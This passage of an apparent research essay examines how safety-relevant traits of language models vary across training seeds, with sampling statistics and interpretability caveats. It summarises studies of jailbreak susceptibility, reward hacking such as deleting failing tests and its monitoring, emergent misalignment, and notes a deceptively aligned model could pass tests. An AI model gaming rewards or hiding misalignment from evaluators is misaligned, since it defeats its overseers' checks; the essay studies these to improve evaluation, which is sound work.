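In one experiment, transformers learned to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are incorrectly nested. A network could therefore succeed in training by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. Testing on the excluded strings shows which rule a network learned, because networks that check nesting score near 1 and networks that count score near 0.

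According to the theory behind the method, when two solutions fit the data equally well, training favors the one that leaves more room for the weights to vary. The local learning coefficient measures this room, and a lower value means more of it. Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's. They found two types, "almost nested" and "almost equal," and added more of each to separate training sets. Both rules classify all the added strings identically, so the strings are not direct evidence for either rule.

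They trained 100 networks on each set, using ten seeds and ten shufflings of the data. On the original data, most networks counted and some checked nesting, with an average score of 0.310 on the excluded strings. With extra "almost nested" strings, all 100 learned to count, and the average fell to 0.004. With extra "almost equal" strings, more networks checked nesting, and the average rose to 0.497.

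The second intervention worked for a reason Wang and Murfet had not intended. They meant to make counting less favored, but the new strings lowered the coefficient for both rules, and more so for nesting. They suggest the changes to the data were too large for a formula that assumes very small changes.

#### What this does for the objection

All 100 networks trained with "almost nested" strings counted, so the outcome would look fully canalized to a researcher who had seen only those networks. But many networks check nesting when trained on a different mixture of strings, which both rules still classify identically. This supports the objection, since agreement between seeds did not reveal how sensitive the outcome was to the data.

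This experiment provides limited support. Models trained on the original data already learned either rule depending on the seed, so the experiment did not start from the extreme case in which almost every seed leads to the same rule. The intervention also lasted for all of training, whereas a strict test of path dependence would change the data briefly early on and then restore the original data.

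In Wang and Murfet's other experiment, normal training gave more uniform results. The experiment studied the induction circuit, which lets a language model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In a two-layer model with 3 million parameters, the circuit normally formed with one or sometimes two of the attention heads that do the copying. Giving zero weight to the tokens that most favored the circuit almost entirely prevented it in four runs. Giving them four times the normal weight made it form earlier, often with three such heads. The effect of zero weighting is less surprising than the parentheses result, because zero weighting removed most of the benefit of learning the circuit.

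Both experiments used small models and simple tasks, and measuring susceptibilities takes a lot of compute. Wang and Murfet say that the connection between their structural measurements and safety properties needs further study.

### How many runs are enough?

If a share $p$ of runs acquire a trait, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 10 percent of training runs acquire a trait, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten runs is 65 percent, and it takes 29 runs to raise that chance to 95 percent.

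Now suppose that none of the $n$ runs has the trait. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5 percent of the time is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, none with the trait | 95% upper bound on the trait's rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

The bound is a cautious limit rather than a best guess. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely beforehand, ten runs without the trait would leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next run has it.

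These figures also assume a perfect test. If the test detects the trait in only half of the models that have it, a rate of 10 percent looks like 5 percent, and it takes 59 runs instead of 29 to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the trait at least once.

Repeating large runs is rarely practical. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with seven billion weights each. Each model took about 15,000 graphics-processor hours, so 29 would take about 435,000. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, are far larger. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, said in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that companies rarely give outside researchers access to intermediate checkpoints, and that seeing more than one training run of a large model is rarer still.

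When a developer trains a frontier model once and finds no sign of a trait, the result may be strong evidence about that model. But it rules out only the possibility that the training recipe produces the trait in more than 95 percent of runs. Earlier generations without the trait add less evidence than repeated runs of the same recipe would, because each generation usually has new data, a new size and new training methods.

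### Do safety-relevant traits vary between seeds?

The largest of the recent experiments concerns refusals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from 75 models with a billion weights each, one for every combination of 25 datasets and three pre-training seeds. They gave each model the same safety training with two further seeds, producing 150 models. Each of these responded 20 times to each of about 3,200 harmful requests worded to get past its safety training.

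The team correlated how often two models failed to refuse each request. Models from the same pre-training run correlated at 0.984, even with different safety-training seeds. Changing the pre-training seed lowered the correlation to 0.811, and changing the dataset as well lowered it only to 0.779. The pre-training seed therefore affected which requests a model refused far more than the dataset did.

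For overall refusal rates, the dataset accounted for an estimated 49 percent of the variance between models, the pre-training run for 32 percent and the safety-training seed for 19 percent, all with wide margins of error. So the dataset helped predict how often a model would refuse, but was much less useful for predicting which requests it would refuse.

Chang and colleagues repeated one pre-training run twice with the same seed, but small differences in computation made the runs diverge, and the three resulting families of models correlated at an average of only 0.844. The software that labeled the responses missed many refusals, but the researchers' own labels for four of the models showed a similar gap between models that shared a pre-training run and models that came from separate runs.

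#### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated such fine-tuning with five seeds per setting. Harmfulness rose substantially every time, so the direction of the change was well canalized, though its size was less so. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score after fine-tuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

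*ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports that two traits of a Turkish language model with 151 million weights differed in how much they varied across training seeds. Models trained from three seeds with the released recipe failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials about the model's identity, which is more variation than 50 trials would normally produce by chance. But refusals of dangerous requests stayed fixed across seeds once the training data covered the whole class of request.

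*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied human-like biases in judgment in language models fine-tuned with three random seeds. For some biases, scores were near zero with certain seeds and much higher with others, though averaging over seeds revealed more stable patterns.

#### Reward hacking and reinforcement learning

Reward hacking means earning a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) penalized a coding model for cheating during reinforcement learning, using a monitor of its internal activity. Strong penalties reduced the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent. These figures don't measure variation between seeds.

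Reinforcement learning may be especially sensitive to chance because the model learns from rewards for its own answers, and an early lucky answer changes what it tries next. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) suggests this after comparing political agreement across five training methods on three models, with three seeds each. On all three models, agreement varied least between seeds under direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers.

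#### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as risky financial advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. There is less direct evidence about seeds here. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behavior across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. Comparing only overall rates between seeds could therefore miss such differences.

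In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping to find a run that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. No run stood out, and the apparent differences shrank as the team asked more test questions, which suggests that much of the variation was measurement noise.

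Changes to the data had more effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the examples, such as response length. Yet *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found broadly similar rates of misalignment in three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice (26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent). Emergent misalignment may therefore be fairly insensitive to the topic and the learning schedule but sensitive to the form of the examples. This reading is tentative because the experiments used different models and tests.

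### Partial remedies

Small proxy runs are the way to estimate a distribution with the least compute. They worked reasonably well for refusals, where changing the pre-training seed lowered the correlation on one dataset by about 0.2 in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, and by 0.17 in models with a billion. But small models may overstate the spread, since Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that stable predictions may require a certain size. They may also understate it if they agree only because none of them can do the task yet. Proxy runs are more convincing when the spread follows a clear trend across several model sizes.

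Developers can also train one large model most of the way, save a checkpoint and finish training from there several times with different seeds. This takes much less compute than repeating the whole run, but it captures only the randomness that comes after the checkpoint. Someone who repeated only the safety training in Chang and colleagues' experiment would have seen a correlation of 0.984 and thought that refusals were extremely well canalized, because they would have missed the difference between pre-training runs.

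Branching somewhat earlier may help. Chang and colleagues cite 2026 work by Lu and colleagues in which branches of one pre-training run differed only in the last 1 percent of their text but refused differently after identical further training. For a developer who plans to keep the same pre-trained model, though, late branches are the right way to measure how much its next round of safety training could vary.

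Early signs of instability would be more useful still, because they could be used to flag problems during the run itself, but so far they are unreliable. *An Emergent Mirage* tracked the size of the training updates and the similarity of the weight changes, and neither consistently predicted when misalignment would begin. The PolyPythias team's statistical model of training needed most of the run before it could predict final performance. *SimHack* (2026), which aims to predict when reward hacking will become detectable, records step-by-step data from ten seeds for each model in one of its settings. With such data, researchers can test a warning sign found in some runs on other runs.

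Researchers have had more success predicting *where* emergent misalignment will spread. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far a prompt lies from the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representation. In all twelve settings, more distant prompts tended to be less affected. Zhang and colleagues used the model's activity before fine-tuning to explain 20 to 50 percent of the variation in alignment scores between questions. Both methods rank questions for a given kind of fine-tuning, but neither can predict which of two seeds will produce the worse model.

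Re-testing each trained model is the most dependable remedy, because it replaces a prediction with a measurement. Chang and colleagues recommend it even for a new pre-training run on the same data. They found that runs differed enough to identify which of 75 pre-training runs a model came from in 98 percent of trials, using only its refusal rates on 50 randomly chosen requests. Testing still covers only the chosen inputs, and a deceptively aligned model would probably pass. Claims about the training recipe require testing more than one model. When Chang and colleagues ranked two datasets by comparing one model from each, the order was the reverse of the one they got from the full set of models 23 percent of the time.

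Cost limits how far developers can apply this to large models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for instance, used five seeds for each deliberately misaligned model with 7 to 20 billion weights, but only one seed at 70 billion.

### When does an interpretability finding carry over?

Suppose researchers find the circuit a model uses for some task, and the developer then retrains the model. If the developer changed only the last stage of training, the circuit may well have survived, and a quick causal test can confirm it. After a new pre-training run, the old finding is only a hypothesis about the new model.

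How reliable a hypothesis is depends partly on how specific it is. The hypothesis that some head attends to the previous token held across the Pythia seeds, but the layer containing that head varied. Reliability also depends on how many runs researchers have already checked. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tested whether the activity of a 410-million-weight Pythia model matched a simple algorithm for working out whom a sentence refers to. The main result held for most of five seeds, but one model never learned the task, and the team found no match in another, possibly because the matching procedure had trained badly.

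Comparing runs can also strengthen the original finding. Saphra points out that if a structure and a behavior rise and fall together across many seeds, with everything else held fixed, they are probably linked. A structure found in one model might instead be a leftover from early training that the finished model no longer needs.

A finding is reasonably safe to apply to a retrained model when the training recipe is unchanged, several earlier runs have passed the same causal test, and the claim concerns a kind of component rather than its exact location. Even then, five successes out of five are consistent with exceptions in up to 45 percent of runs. Where safety depends on the circuit, researchers should repeat the causal test on the retrained model.
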